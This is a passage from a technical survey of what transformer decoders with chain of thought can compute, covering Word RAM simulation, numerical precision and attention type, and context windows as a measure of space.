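The hierarchy theorem applies to arbitrarily large polynomial budgets. For example, it guarantees that there is a problem decoders can solve with n^10.1 tokens but not with n^10. But its problems are padded versions of problems built by diagonalisation, which are of little interest outside the proof. The lower bounds apply to natural problems, but every bound is linear in the length of the input.

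Stronger lower bounds would be hard to prove because decoders can simulate Turing machines with one token per step. If someone proved that graph reachability takes n² tokens, they would also have proved that no multi-tape Turing machine can solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps. Amiri and colleagues note that such bounds on Turing machines have been extremely hard to prove, even for NP-complete problems.

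Tomlinson and colleagues consider the opposite direction, deriving lower bounds for decoders from lower bounds for Turing machines. For instance, if every Turing machine needs at least n⁴ steps to solve a problem, then by Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound a decoder needs about n² tokens, up to logarithmic factors. But a Turing machine bound of n² steps or less gives no useful bound on tokens, because a Turing machine can already take that long to simulate the decoder reading its input. For specific problems in P, such as reachability, hardly any lower bounds above linear time are known.

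## How many tokens do textbook algorithms with random memory access need?

Programmers rarely count Turing machine steps. The textbook claim that an algorithm sorts n items in about n log n steps assumes a random-access computer, which can go straight to any memory cell. A Turing machine's head has to pass through every cell on the way. A random-access computer can read the middle symbol of a million in one step, while a Turing machine with its head at the start takes half a million. A decoder that simulates the Turing machine writes a token for each of those steps, although a single attention head could have fetched the symbol at once.

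*Faster enumeration of primes* (Harvey, 2026) describes how this affects the problem of finding all primes up to N. Sieve methods mark numbers in a long table, jumping between distant cells. Before 2026, the fastest methods took about N/log log N steps on a random-access computer that handles log N bits at a time. The best Turing machine program known then took about N log N steps, which is more by a factor of log N × log log N. Handling fewer bits at a time might account for the factor of log N, but not for the additional log log N.

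### The Word RAM

The usual model of a random-access computer is the Word RAM, which Michael Fredman and Dan Willard introduced in 1990. Its memory consists of numbered cells that each hold one word of w bits. In one step, the machine can read or write the cell at any address, or add, compare or otherwise combine two words. An address is a word, so a program can calculate it or read it from another cell. The machine also has a fixed number of registers and a program counter, which holds the number of the current line.

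The word size w is a constant multiple of log(n + t), where n is the length of the input and t is the number of steps. A program can use on the order of n + t cells in t steps, so words of this size are just long enough to give every cell an address. Without a limit on word size, the step count would be a poor measure of computation, because a program could double a number t times to get a number with about t bits, then process all of those bits in a single addition.

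Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, show how a multi-tape Turing machine can simulate a random-access machine. The Turing machine uses one work tape to list the address and contents of every cell the program has written to, sorted by address. For each instruction, it makes a few passes along this tape to find and update the cells it needs. For a Word RAM, the list has at most about t entries of about 2w bits each. One pass takes up to about t · w steps, so the whole run takes about t² · w, or t² ignoring the logarithmic factor. A decoder that simulates this Turing machine with one token per step also needs about t² tokens.

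### A log of memory writes

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that simulates the Word RAM directly, without simulating a tape. For programs that run for at least n steps, the number of tokens per instruction depends only on the word size and the program.

As in the Turing machine simulation, the decoder writes only what changes, but one token per step is no longer enough. A Word RAM can access any memory cell, so the decoder has to write the full address. It records each change as a memory block, which consists of an opening marker, a separator, the w bits of the address, another separator and the w bits of the new contents. The registers and the program counter also have addresses, so the decoder can record every change in this form. After the last block of an instruction, it writes an end marker.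 An instruction that changes K cells therefore needs 2Kw + 3K + 1 tokens.

Suppose words have 4 bits, and line 3 of a program copies the number 9 from a register to cell 6. The first block contains the address 0110 and the contents 1001. The second contains the address 0000, which stores the program counter, and the contents 0100, for line 4. With the markers, the two blocks take 23 tokens.

To read a cell, one attention head compares its address with the address in every block and picks the latest match. Another head fetches the contents, which are always the same distance from the start of the block. If no block matches, the decoder uses the cell's initial value, which is built into the weights.

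The decoder processes each instruction in successive layers. It first looks up the program counter to find the current line, then fetches the words that line uses. If the line refers to the cell whose address is in register 2, the fetch takes two lookups, one for the register and one for the cell. A feed-forward network then computes the result and the number of the next line, and the last layers select the token to write.

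Writing the result takes many decoding steps, and in the meantime the log ends with an unfinished block. If the instruction adds 1 to cell 6, for example, a new lookup of cell 6 might find the partly written result instead of the old value. The decoder therefore calculates the whole result at the previous end marker, where every block is complete. At each later token, an attention head copies the next bit of the result from that marker.

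A fixed number of layers is enough to add or compare two words, but not to multiply or divide them. The decoder does long multiplication in w rounds and stores the intermediate results in reserved memory cells. Each round takes on the order of w tokens, so a multiplication takes on the order of w² tokens.

### Wider networks, hidden vectors and recurrence

In the construction described so far, the decoder stores a word as a vector with one entry per bit. It assembles the word from the log using w attention heads, one per bit, and each head needs about w entries to identify the right position. The network's width, the number of entries in its vectors, is therefore on the order of w², which is polylogarithmic in n + t (a power of log(n + t)).

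The required width grows slowly with input length. Ignoring constant factors, sorting a million items with 25-bit words requires a width of 625, and sorting a billion items with 35-bit words requires 1,225. But longer inputs still require new parameters, which training on short inputs could not have set.

This decoder stores numbers with fixed precision and uses hard attention that picks the last position when several tie. A bonus for later positions, like the one in the Turing machine simulation, would not work here. With fixed precision, the bonus must rise by at least a constant amount from each position to the next, so in a long text it would outweigh the w matching bits of the address.

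Li and colleagues also give two constructions with fixed width and parameters that do not change with the input. Both use numbers with logarithmic precision and store a word v as a layer-norm hash, the four-number code from the Turing machine simulation. The hash works well for matching addresses, but the decoder also has to recover the individual bits of v to write them down.

The decoder can find the bits of v by repeated halving. Every earlier position j supplies the hash of 2j as a key and the hash of j as a value. The decoder uses the hash of v − 1 as its query, and the best match returns v/2, rounded down. For v = 13, the query 12 matches j = 6. Since 13 − 2 · 6 = 1, the last bit is 1. Halving 6, 3 and 1 in the same way gives the remaining bits, 0, 1 and 1. This works only if v is no larger than the decoder's current position. Li and colleagues therefore split words into smaller pieces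 and let the simulated program idle until the text is long enough.

The difficulty is passing the 6 to the next halving. The network computes it in an upper layer, but the lower layers cannot read it at the next decoding step because each layer attends only to the output of the layer below. The token the decoder has just written cannot carry the 6 either, because it contains only one bit. Doing all the halvings in one decoding step would take more layers for longer words.

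One solution is a continuous chain of thought, in which each decoding step passes on a vector as well as a token. The vector can contain the hash of 6. The other is a hybrid model with a linear recurrent layer below its attention layers. This layer keeps a state h, which it updates at each position to Ah + c, where A and c depend on the current input to the layer. If the state contains (x, y), with x/y = v, and the last bit of v is b, the update

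(x, y) → (½(x − b · y), y)

changes (13, 1) to (6, 1). The state goes directly from one position to the next, so the decoder does not have to write it down.

Both models can also turn bits back into a number by repeatedly halving a running total and adding the next bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the totals are 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625, and doubling the last one three times gives 13.

To execute an instruction, these decoders simulate a small Turing machine that works on the bits of the operands. If that machine takes κ(w) steps, the instruction takes on the order of κ(w) tokens. A faster Turing machine for an instruction therefore reduces its token count. Harvey cites an algorithm that multiplies two w-bit numbers in about w log w steps, so multiplication would take far fewer than the w² tokens of the schoolbook method.

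| | Polylogarithmic width | Continuous chain of thought | Linear recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | On the order of w² | Fixed | Fixed |
| Precision | Fixed | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| Hard attention | Picks the last of tied positions | Averages over tied positions | Averages over tied positions |
| New parameters for longer inputs? | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens per instruction, without multiplication or division | w | w | w |
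| Tokens per instruction, with schoolbook multiplication and division | w² | w² | w² |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved their theorems for a decoder that has fixed width and passes on only tokens, and none of the three fits that description. Li and colleagues leave open whether such a decoder can simulate a Word RAM this efficiently. The general method for such a decoder is still to simulate the Word RAM through a Turing machine, which takes about t² tokens.

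Direct simulation is no slower for programs that do suit a tape. Harvey explains how a random-access machine can simulate about log t Turing machine steps with a constant number of instructions, after preparing a table of what the Turing machine does over its next several steps, given its state and the cells near its heads. A decoder that writes about w tokens per instruction would therefore average about one token per Turing machine step.

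### Why a word takes about w tokens

No decoder with a fixed vocabulary can write arbitrary words with much fewer than w tokens each. If the vocabulary has a tokens, there are aᵏ different texts of k tokens. A w-bit word has 2ʷ possible values, and each value needs its own text. So aᵏ must be at least 2ʷ, which means

k ≥ w / log₂ a

The vocabulary doesn't grow with the input, so k is at least proportional to w. By the same counting argument, writing t words takes at least on the order of t · w tokens, even if they are encoded together. The log of memory writes matches this bound up to a constant factor if the program doesn't multiply or divide, and up to an extra factor of w if it does. A larger vocabulary reduces only the constant factor. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 25-bit word could fit into two tokens.

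The bound applies to chains that write out every word the program stores, but a decoder may be able to solve the same problem without doing so. For palindromes of n symbols, the decoder described earlier writes n/2 tokens and no addresses. Simulating a Word RAM program that compares the same pairs would take on the order of n log n tokens.

### Sorting a million items

A good sorting program for a Word RAM takes about n log₂ n steps, which is 20 million for a million items. Since log₂(n + t) is a little over 24, we take the words and items to be 25 bits long. Sorting requires no multiplication, so direct simulation takes about 20 million × 25 = 500 million tokens.

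Li and colleagues assume that if a transformer simulates a Turing machine running the algorithm, each of the n log n steps may require a head to cross the whole list. The total is then n² log n steps, or about 20 trillion tokens, which is 40,000 times as many as the direct simulation needs.

But this comparison mechanically translates a program written for random access. A Turing machine can sort much faster with merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones and reads each list from beginning to end. *Effective Guessing Has Unlikely Consequences* (2021) describes a version that uses a fixed number of tapes and reads and writes them only in sequence. Harvey gives the same running time, on the order of b · n log n steps for n items of b bits. The table leaves out constant factors.

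| Program that the decoder simulates | Tokens per run | For a million items |
|---|---|---|
| Word RAM program, directly | w · n log n | 500 million |
| Word RAM program, translated for a Turing machine | n² log n | 20 trillion |
| Merge sort written for a Turing machine | b · n log n | 500 million |

An ordinary decoder can therefore sort with about as many tokens as the new constructions if it simulates the right Turing machine. Li and colleagues support their estimate with a proof that sorting on a single tape takes at least about n²/log n steps, but the decoder can simulate machines with several tapes. *The Movement Complexity of Sorting* (Wang, 2026) cites a lower bound for an intermediate case, machines with a read-only input tape and one work tape. Such a machine needs at least about N^1.5/√(log N) steps to sort an N-bit input made up of strings of 3 log N bits each.

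Direct simulation is more useful for programs that nobody has rearranged to suit a tape. For example, Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths chooses the next point to visit based on the distances it has found so far, so it can't read its data in order. No one knows whether some other Turing machine program could always avoid the quadratic slowdown.

In practice, the constant factors would be large. An instruction that changes two 25-bit cells takes 107 tokens instead of 25, and each comparison in a sorting program takes several instructions, so the chain would be billions of tokens long.

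The token count also leaves out the search through the log, which Cook and Reckhow's machine must do step by step. For a chain of 500 million tokens, each attention head in each layer makes about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, far more than the 20 trillion steps of the translated Turing machine. If a Turing machine could simulate t tokens of one of these decoders in t^1.9 steps, it could simulate t steps of a Word RAM in t^1.9 steps, apart from logarithmic factors, which would be faster than the quadratic simulation.

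## How do numerical precision and the type of attention change the result?

Most of the constructions so far use hard attention and numbers whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Trained models use softmax attention instead, and often round their numbers to 16 or 8 bits with little loss in performance. Precision matters because long numbers can store information in their digits, and this memory is missed when we count only tokens, layers or vector entries.

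### A tape inside two numbers

Theorists faced this problem in the 1990s when they compared recurrent neural networks with Turing machines. A recurrent network has a fixed set of units that each hold one number. At every step, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the units' numbers and the current input, then applies a function σ to the sum, which replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

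Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) that recurrent neural networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine in linear time. A single network of about 1,000 units is universal, so it can run any program.

A network of fixed size can do this because one number q can hold a whole stack of bits, which is a list that changes only at one end. The empty stack is q = 0, and pushing a bit b onto the stack changes q to

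q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 gives 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.859375, which are 0.11, 0.0111 and 0.110111 in binary. Each push shifts the old digits two places to the right and puts 11 in front for a 1, or 01 for a 0. A stack of m bits therefore needs 2m binary digits.

The network reads the top bit, b, by computing σ(4q − 2). If b is 1, q is at least 3/4 and the result is 1. If b is 0, q is less than 1/2 and the result is 0. To remove the top bit, the network computes 4q − (2b + 1), which turns 0.859375 back into 0.4375. Using one binary digit per bit would be shorter, but then stacks with different top bits could have almost equal values, such as 0.01111 and 0.1 in binary, and a fixed weighted sum could not reliably separate them. The unused range between 1/2 and 3/4 keeps the values of such stacks apart.

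The network represents the tape as two stacks. One holds the cells to the left of the head, and the other holds the cell under the head and everything to its right. When the head moves right, the network pops a symbol from the right stack and pushes the newly written symbol onto the left one. It computes the outcome x of every possible move, then selects the correct one by computing σ(x + g − 1), where g is 1 for the correct move and 0 for the others. The result is x for the correct move and 0 for the rest.

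The number of steps in this simulation is a reasonable measure of time, but the number of units does not measure space. When the simulated machine fills a million cells with bits, the network still has the same number of units, but its two stack numbers together have two million binary digits.

A better measure of a recurrent network's space is the number of bits needed to specify one of the states it can reach on inputs of length up to n, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those states. Pushing n bits onto a stack can produce 2ⁿ different numbers, so the stack uses n bits of space. A unit that starts at 1 and halves its number whenever the input contains a 1 can reach only n + 1 values, so it uses about log₂ n bits, even though 2⁻ⁿ has n digits after the point. Floating-point formats can store such numbers compactly because they store the exponent separately.

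A recurrent network's computational power also depends on its weights. With integer weights, the activation function σ outputs only 0 or 1, so the network has finitely many states and is a finite automaton. With rational weights, recurrent networks can decide the same problems as Turing machines, and in polynomial time they can decide exactly the problems in P. A Turing machine can simulate such a network with only polynomial slowdown, because the weights have a common denominator and each step therefore adds at most a fixed number of digits to each unit's value.

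Real weights are more powerful because one weight can contain infinitely many digits of information that no program could compute. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, found that networks with a fixed structure can solve any decision problem in exponential time. A single weight can list the answers for all strings in order, and the network reads the digits one at a time until it reaches the answer for its input. In polynomial time it can't read that far, but it can still solve the problems in P/poly, the class of problems that have polynomial-size circuits, even if no program can generate those circuits. Some of these problems are undecidable, so no Turing machine can solve them.

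### Three conventions for transformers

A transformer can also store a Turing machine's tape in its numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, by Moritz Brösamle and Stephan Eckstein, describes a 2020 construction by Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal in which a transformer imitates Siegelmann and Sontag's network. Each step passes the next a whole vector whose digits contain the tape, so the precision has to grow in proportion to the space s(n).

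A decoder that passes only tokens from one step to the next can do less of this. Pérez and colleagues require every output to represent a symbol from a finite alphabet. However, a decoder could still use high-precision numbers to do a great deal of hidden computation within a single decoding step, so a theorem about decoders has to specify the precision. Researchers use three main conventions for precision.

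With unbounded precision, the transformer calculates exactly with fractions of any length. This makes it easier to prove that a construction exists, but there is no limit on how many steps a Turing machine may need to imitate a single addition. Exact arithmetic with fractions also rules out softmax, because the exponential of any rational number except 0 is irrational.

With logarithmic precision, each number used in processing a text of N tokens has a constant multiple of log N bits. Twenty bits can number a million positions and are about enough to represent a uniform average over them, since the averages k/i and (k + 1)/i over i positions differ by 1/i. Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder needs such averages to find the tape heads. But a vector with a fixed number of entries still has only about log N bits in total, far too few for a tape of N cells. The decoder must therefore look up the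 tape's contents in the text, so the token count stays meaningful. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists often assume logarithmic precision.

With constant precision, a vector of fixed width has only a fixed number of possible values. Eight entries of 4 bits each allow about 4.3 billion different vectors, so in a text with more positions than that, at least two positions must have the same vector. Trained models with thousands of entries per vector have a limit far beyond any practical text length, but the limit matters for theorems about inputs of every length.

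Constant precision also makes counting hard. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so an average of 501/1,000 rounds to 0.5. If the network adds ones and rounds after each addition, the total never gets past 256, because 257 rounds back to 256.

When a transformer rounds therefore affects which problems it can solve. The AC0 limit mentioned earlier, for decoders with constant precision and no chain of thought, holds if the network rounds after every addition. If it added exactly and rounded only the final average, the result would jump from 0.5 to the next available number once the share of ones passed about 0.502. Detecting that jump is essentially the majority problem, which no AC0 circuit family can solve.

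Pérez and colleagues show that their encoder-decoder transformer is not Turing complete with fixed precision. Without position vectors, the strings aabb and aaabbb contain the same proportions of each letter, so every attention average over the input is the same for both. The decoder then produces the same outputs for both strings, however long it runs, so it can't determine whether the number of a's is even. Fixed-precision position vectors can take only finitely many values, so adding them just enlarges the alphabet, and the same problem arises for the larger alphabet.

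The argument depends on their architecture, in which an unmasked encoder reads the input. Li and Wang avoid the problem even at constant precision by using attention to fixed distances within a sliding window.

### Which precision did Pérez and colleagues use?

Comparisons of these constructions differ on the precision used in the original proof. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, classify the 2019 version as using unbounded precision. Li and Wang, like Brösamle and Eckstein, classify the 2021 version as using logarithmic precision.

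In their 2021 paper, Pérez and colleagues assume arbitrary precision in their main theorem but need only about log T(n) bits for a run of T(n) steps. The theorem also covers machines with no known time limit, so no number of bits chosen in advance is enough for every run, even though the numbers are short at any given step.

In the proof's formulas, the number of bits needed for each denominator at position i is a constant multiple of log i. At i = 1,000,000, the largest denominator in the position vector is i², or 10¹², which takes 40 bits. The average that gives the head position has denominator i + 1, and the attention scores have denominators of at most 3(i + 1)⁴, which takes about 82 bits. A recurrent network that stored a million tape cells in its digits would need about two million bits.

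The main theorem therefore assumes unbounded precision, but the construction uses only logarithmic precision, so a comparison of resources should list it as logarithmic.

### Wide vectors instead of long numbers

A decoder can also store a position by spreading its bits over many entries of a vector. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) do this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, using numbers of constant precision and vectors whose width grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Cui and colleagues list this construction under logarithmic precision in their table because they count bits per token rather than per number.

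The decoder simulates a Boolean circuit and writes the value of one gate per token. For example, three gates can determine whether exactly one of two input bits is 1. With the inputs at positions 1 and 2, the gates are

- gate 3: input 1 OR input 2
- gate 4: NOT (input 1 AND input 2)
- gate 5: gate 3 AND gate 4

On the input 10, the decoder writes 1, 1, 1. Before the decoder writes the value of gate 5, the position vector supplies the gate's type and the addresses 3 and 4. Attention fetches the tokens at those addresses, and the feed-forward network combines them.

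Binary addresses are easy to match. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, an address of r bits has an inner product of r with itself and at most r − 2 with any other address. The gap is at least 2 however long the text is, and doubling the text's length adds only one bit to each address. The gaps between layer-norm hashes, by contrast, shrink as the text grows.

A circuit with about t log t gates can reproduce t steps of a multi-tape Turing machine, so the decoder needs about t log t tokens instead of t. The number of parameters increases more, because the position vectors contain the circuit's entire wiring diagram. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that these vectors take on the order of t(log t)² parameters for a run of t steps, or about 400 million for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the number of parameters depends only on the simulated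 machine.

These position vectors can also contain information that no program can compute, as a real-valued weight in a recurrent network can. If each input length may have its own circuit, decoders with polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P/poly, including some undecidable ones.

With constant precision and rounding after every addition, a transformer can't compute parity with a chain of only about log n tokens. The circuit described earlier checks all possible texts of log n tokens in parallel. Each check is now an AC0 computation, so the whole circuit is also in AC0, and AC0 circuits can't compute parity. A chain of linear length is enough, because repeating the three gates above for each new bit gives the parity of n bits in 3(n − 1) tokens.

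### Making softmax behave like hard attention

Pérez and colleagues call hard attention fundamental to their proof, because the decoder must read one particular earlier token. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that softmax can simulate most forms of hard attention, for example with suitable position vectors. The difficulty depends on how far apart the scores are.

Let β be the gap between the highest score and the next lower one. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that the weights from softmax and from averaging hard attention differ, added up over n positions, by at most

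2n · e^(−β)

A position with a lower score gets at most e^(−β) times the weight of a top position, and there are fewer than n such positions. The top positions lose as much weight as these positions receive, which doubles the total difference and limits it to 2ne^(−β). For a million positions, this limit is about 0.23 with a gap of β = 16 and 0.0000002 with a gap of 30.

Multiplying the query and key matrices by a constant c multiplies every score by c², so a network can widen the gaps between scores. But Merrill and Sabharwal's gaps are tiny, only about 0.000009 between the two writes to cell 4 in the palindrome run shown earlier. To bring the bound below 1/4 for the 16 visible positions, the network would have to multiply its scores by more than 500,000. If the text became ten times as long, the gaps would shrink by a factor of roughly 10,000, so the weights would have to grow with the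 length of the text.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by designing a hard-attention decoder whose vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1. Its queries and keys have integer inner products, so unequal scores differ by at least 1 before the usual division by the square root of the number of entries in a key. With 100 entries per key and a text of a million tokens, c = 13 brings the bound below 1/4, and with 200 entries and a trillion tokens, c = 21 is enough. In general, c grows only as the ¾ power of the logarithm of the text length.

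Small errors could still add up from layer to layer, so an extra feed-forward network after each attention step rounds every entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that value. This works because each entry has only three correct values, but it doubles the number of layers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder, the number of possible values grows with the text, so the correcting network would have to grow in proportion.

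The resulting theorem covers any multi-tape Turing machine and any limit T on both input length and number of steps. For each machine and limit, some softmax decoder reproduces the machine's output on all inputs within that limit. The decoder uses a number of tokens proportional to the steps taken plus the input length, and its layer count and vector length grow with log T.

The theorem holds even if the decoder rounds its vectors and attention weights. The attention weights need the most precision, because when k positions tie, each gets a weight of 1/k, and k can be as large as the number of tokens in the text. A floating-point number can approximate 1/k with a few significant digits and an exponent of about log T, which takes only about log log T bits to store. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

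The table compares constructions that simulate t steps and omits constant factors. Here t is at least the input length, and in the last two rows the network is built for runs of t steps.

| | Bits per number | Entries per vector | Layers | Parameters | Tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | log t | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | t | Hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | t | Hard |
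| Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma | Fixed | log t | Fixed | t(log t)² | t log t | Softmax with rounding |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log log t | log t | log t | (log t)³ | t | Softmax |

Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma also use softmax, but rely on rounding to remove its errors. They make the gaps so wide that every small weight rounds to 0 and the largest rounds to 1. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that a given network can therefore fail if its numbers are too precise, because the small weights no longer round to 0.

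The growing depth in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction also adds computing power. Even without a chain of thought, a decoder with logarithmic depth can recognise any regular language, which a decoder with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can't do unless TC0 equals NC1. The logarithmic-depth decoder uses a finite automaton that recognises the language. For each pair of neighbouring symbols, it first works out which state the automaton would reach from every possible starting state. Later stages combine these results to cover blocks of four symbols, then eight, and so on, so ten stages cover 1,024 symbols.

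The theorem therefore does not show that an ordinary softmax decoder of fixed size can simulate Turing machines this efficiently. The construction in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* keeps the size and weights fixed but can take exponentially many tokens. Whether low-precision softmax decoders need to grow logarithmically is an open question.

### More precision or a larger network?

When a model fails on long chains, constructions with logarithmic precision suggest using more bits per number, while Brösamle and Eckstein's suggests using a larger network. To test both remedies, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve difficult Sudokus by writing out a depth-first search. Each model had vectors of 512 entries and eight attention heads per layer, and trained on 20 billion tokens.

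A six-layer model trained on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens began to fail well below that length. Longer training helped only partly. Switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but increasing the number of layers to eight removed the failure.

This suggests that precision did not limit these models. The evidence that they needed more depth specifically is weaker, because two extra layers also add parameters, and the extra parameters may have made the search easier to learn.

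## Can the context window serve as a measure of space?

A Turing machine can reuse its tape, but a decoder that sees its whole text never frees any memory. On a string of 1,000 symbols, the palindrome machine without a work tape visits only about 1,000 cells. A decoder that simulates it with one token per step ends up with about 500,000 tokens. All of them remain visible, although nearly all record symbols that the machine has since overwritten. The gap is far larger for a machine that counts in binary from 0 to 2⁴⁰, which needs about 40 cells and more than a trillion steps.

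The obvious remedy is to let the decoder see only its most recent tokens, but this would break Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which relies on the record of every move and write since the start. If a machine writes a symbol in its first step and returns to it a million steps later, a window of 1,000 tokens no longer contains that write. A decoder with a short window must therefore copy old information forward before it leaves the window.

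Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that this is always possible, and that the window need not be longer than the tape, up to a constant factor. In their definition, a transformer has a context window of length s if its next token depends only on the last s tokens. WINDOW(s(n)) is the class of problems that a transformer of constant bit-size can decide with a window of length proportional to s(n). Constant bit-size means that neither the number of parameters nor their precision grows with the input. The number of tokens is unlimited. For s(n) ≥ n, the theorem is

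WINDOW(s(n)) = SPACE(s(n))

The context window has to be at least as long as the input, because the decoder cannot read anything outside the window. Its length therefore cannot measure space smaller than the input, such as the logarithmic space of the class L.

### From the window to the tape

One half of the theorem is that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about s(n) cells. The machine stores the last s(n) tokens, each of which takes a constant number of cells because the vocabulary is finite. To find the next token, it computes the transformer's vectors layer by layer. Width and precision are fixed, so each vector has a constant number of bits, and the vectors for all s(n) positions fit into a constant multiple of s(n) cells. The machine then appends the new token, deletes the oldest one and erases its workspace. It can repeat these steps for any number of tokens without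 using more space.

The Turing machine must also be able to compute the window's length. Li and Wang's proof takes this for granted, which is harmless for ordinary lengths such as 2n or n². But the window could have length 2n for some input lengths and 2n + 1 for others, in a pattern that no program can compute. A decoder that can recognise the oldest token in its window could then determine whether the window's length is even or odd, and so solve a problem that no Turing machine can. The theorem therefore needs a window length that a Turing machine can compute within the space bound, much as Le and colleagues' hierarchy theorem needs a time-constructible token budget.

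### From the tape to the window

The other half is harder, because the decoder has to keep a whole tape up to date inside a moving window. Li and Wang use a Post machine as an intermediate step, which has a finite list of states like a Turing machine but a queue instead of a tape. In their version, each step removes exactly one entry from the front of the queue and appends a new one at the rear, so the queue's length never changes.

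The queue holds the cells of the tape in order, as if the ends of the tape were joined in a ring. The Post machine goes round this ring by taking symbols off the front and putting them back at the rear. It must be able to move the head left, onto a cell it has just passed. One way is to keep the latest cell in the machine's state and append it only after reading the next one.

In this example, the tape has the cells a, b, c, d, e, the head is on c, and the Turing machine's next step is to replace c with x and move left. In the table, a capital letter marks the cell under the head. At the start, the queue contains C, d, e, a, and the state holds b.

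| Step | Entry read at the front | Entry appended at the rear | Cell now held in the state | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | x | d, e, a, B |
| 2 | d | x | d | e, a, B, x |
| 3 | e | d | e | a, B, x, d |
| 4 | a | e | a | B, x, d, e |

The machine now reads B and can carry out the next Turing machine step. Moving left on the five-cell tape took four queue steps, while moving right would have taken one because d was next in the queue. On a tape of 1,000 cells, each move left takes 999 queue steps.

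The decoder's window serves as the Post machine's queue, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the rear. Each token consists of a queue entry and the machine's state. To write the next token, the decoder uses the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest.

A single layer with one attention head is enough. The head's scores depend only on how far back a token is. The token s(n) − 1 places before the newest one gets a score of 2, the newest token gets 1, and all others get 0. Hard attention therefore reads the oldest token in the window, and the feed-forward network applies the Post machine's transition table. If the input is shorter than the window, no token is far enough back at first, so the newest token has the highest score. The network detects this and writes blanks until the window is full.

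This decoder doesn't need the layer-norm hash, the running average of moves or the penalty for older writes. Every cell reappears at the same distance, so the decoder never has to search for it. Constant precision is enough because the scores are 0, 1 or 2 however long the text is.

### Polynomial windows and PSPACE

If the window may be polynomially long, the theorem gives

WINDOW(polynomial in n) = PSPACE

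Decoders that write polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P, even if their context window holds all of their text. With a polynomial window and no limit on tokens, they can solve every problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger. Li and Wang mention Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program can search for a solution in polynomial space, but probably not in polynomial time.

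The simplest program for satisfiability uses little space but can take a very long time. It tries all assignments of true and false one after another and reuses the same cells for each. For a formula with 100 variables and a few thousand symbols, a window of a few thousand tokens is enough, but the program may have to try more than 10³⁰ assignments.

The context window limits the length of any run that ends. With a vocabulary of size a, there are only aˢ different windows of length s. If the same window occurs twice, a deterministic decoder will repeat itself forever, so a run that ends has at most about aˢ tokens. Counting a Turing machine's configurations limits its time in the same way.

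A short window can also, in principle, replace a long text. By Williams's theorem, a window of about √(t log t) tokens is enough for any t-step computation of a multi-tape machine, as long as the input fits. The total number of tokens generated may be enormous, however.

### From a tape to two stacks

Each move to the left requires going around the ring, which takes about s(n) tokens, so simulating t(n) steps takes on the order of t(n) · s(n) tokens. This also holds for machines with several tapes, because each queue entry can hold one cell from every tape. For a machine that uses 1,000 cells and runs for a million steps, the decoder writes about a billion tokens, ignoring constant factors.

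In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang reduce the number of tokens per step to s(n)^c, where c can be any positive number if the network is large enough. For c = 0.1, each step takes about 2 tokens (1,000^0.1), so the total is about two million tokens instead of a billion. The context window is still proportional to s(n).

The saving comes from splitting the tape into parts that cycle at different speeds. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, two stacks that meet at the head replace each tape, and every move of the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts one on the other. The machine needs a symbol deeper in a stack only after it has removed the symbols above it.

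### From a stack to queues of growing size

Each stack is spread over several levels of queues. The top of the stack is in a small queue, which takes few steps to cycle through, and deeper symbols are in progressively larger queues. Let m be the number of levels and B the m-th root of s(n), rounded up. Level i has room for 2Bⁱ symbols. For s(n) = 1,000 and m = 3, B is 10, and the levels have room for 20, 200 and 2,000 symbols.

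To put a symbol on the stack, the machine writes it into the first free place in level 1. If that fills level 1, the machine moves the deeper half of level 1's contents to level 2. If level 2 is then full, the machine moves half of level 2's contents to level 3, and so on. To take a symbol off the stack, the machine removes the last one from level 1. If level 1 is then empty, the machine refills half of it from level 2.

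Large transfers are rare because the machine moves only half a level at a time. If it emptied level 1 completely whenever that level filled up, a head moving back and forth around that point could cause a transfer at every step. Instead, a transfer leaves level 1 half full, with ten symbols and ten free places, so at least ten more stack operations must follow before it is full or empty again. A transfer between levels 2 and 3 leaves both lower levels half full, so the next such transfer comes about 100 operations later.

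| Operation | Queue steps needed | Happens at most once every | Average cost per stack operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a symbol in level 1 | 20 | 1 operation | 20 |
| Transfer between levels 1 and 2 | 200 | 10 operations | 20 |
| Transfer between levels 2 and 3 | 2,000 | 100 operations | 20 |

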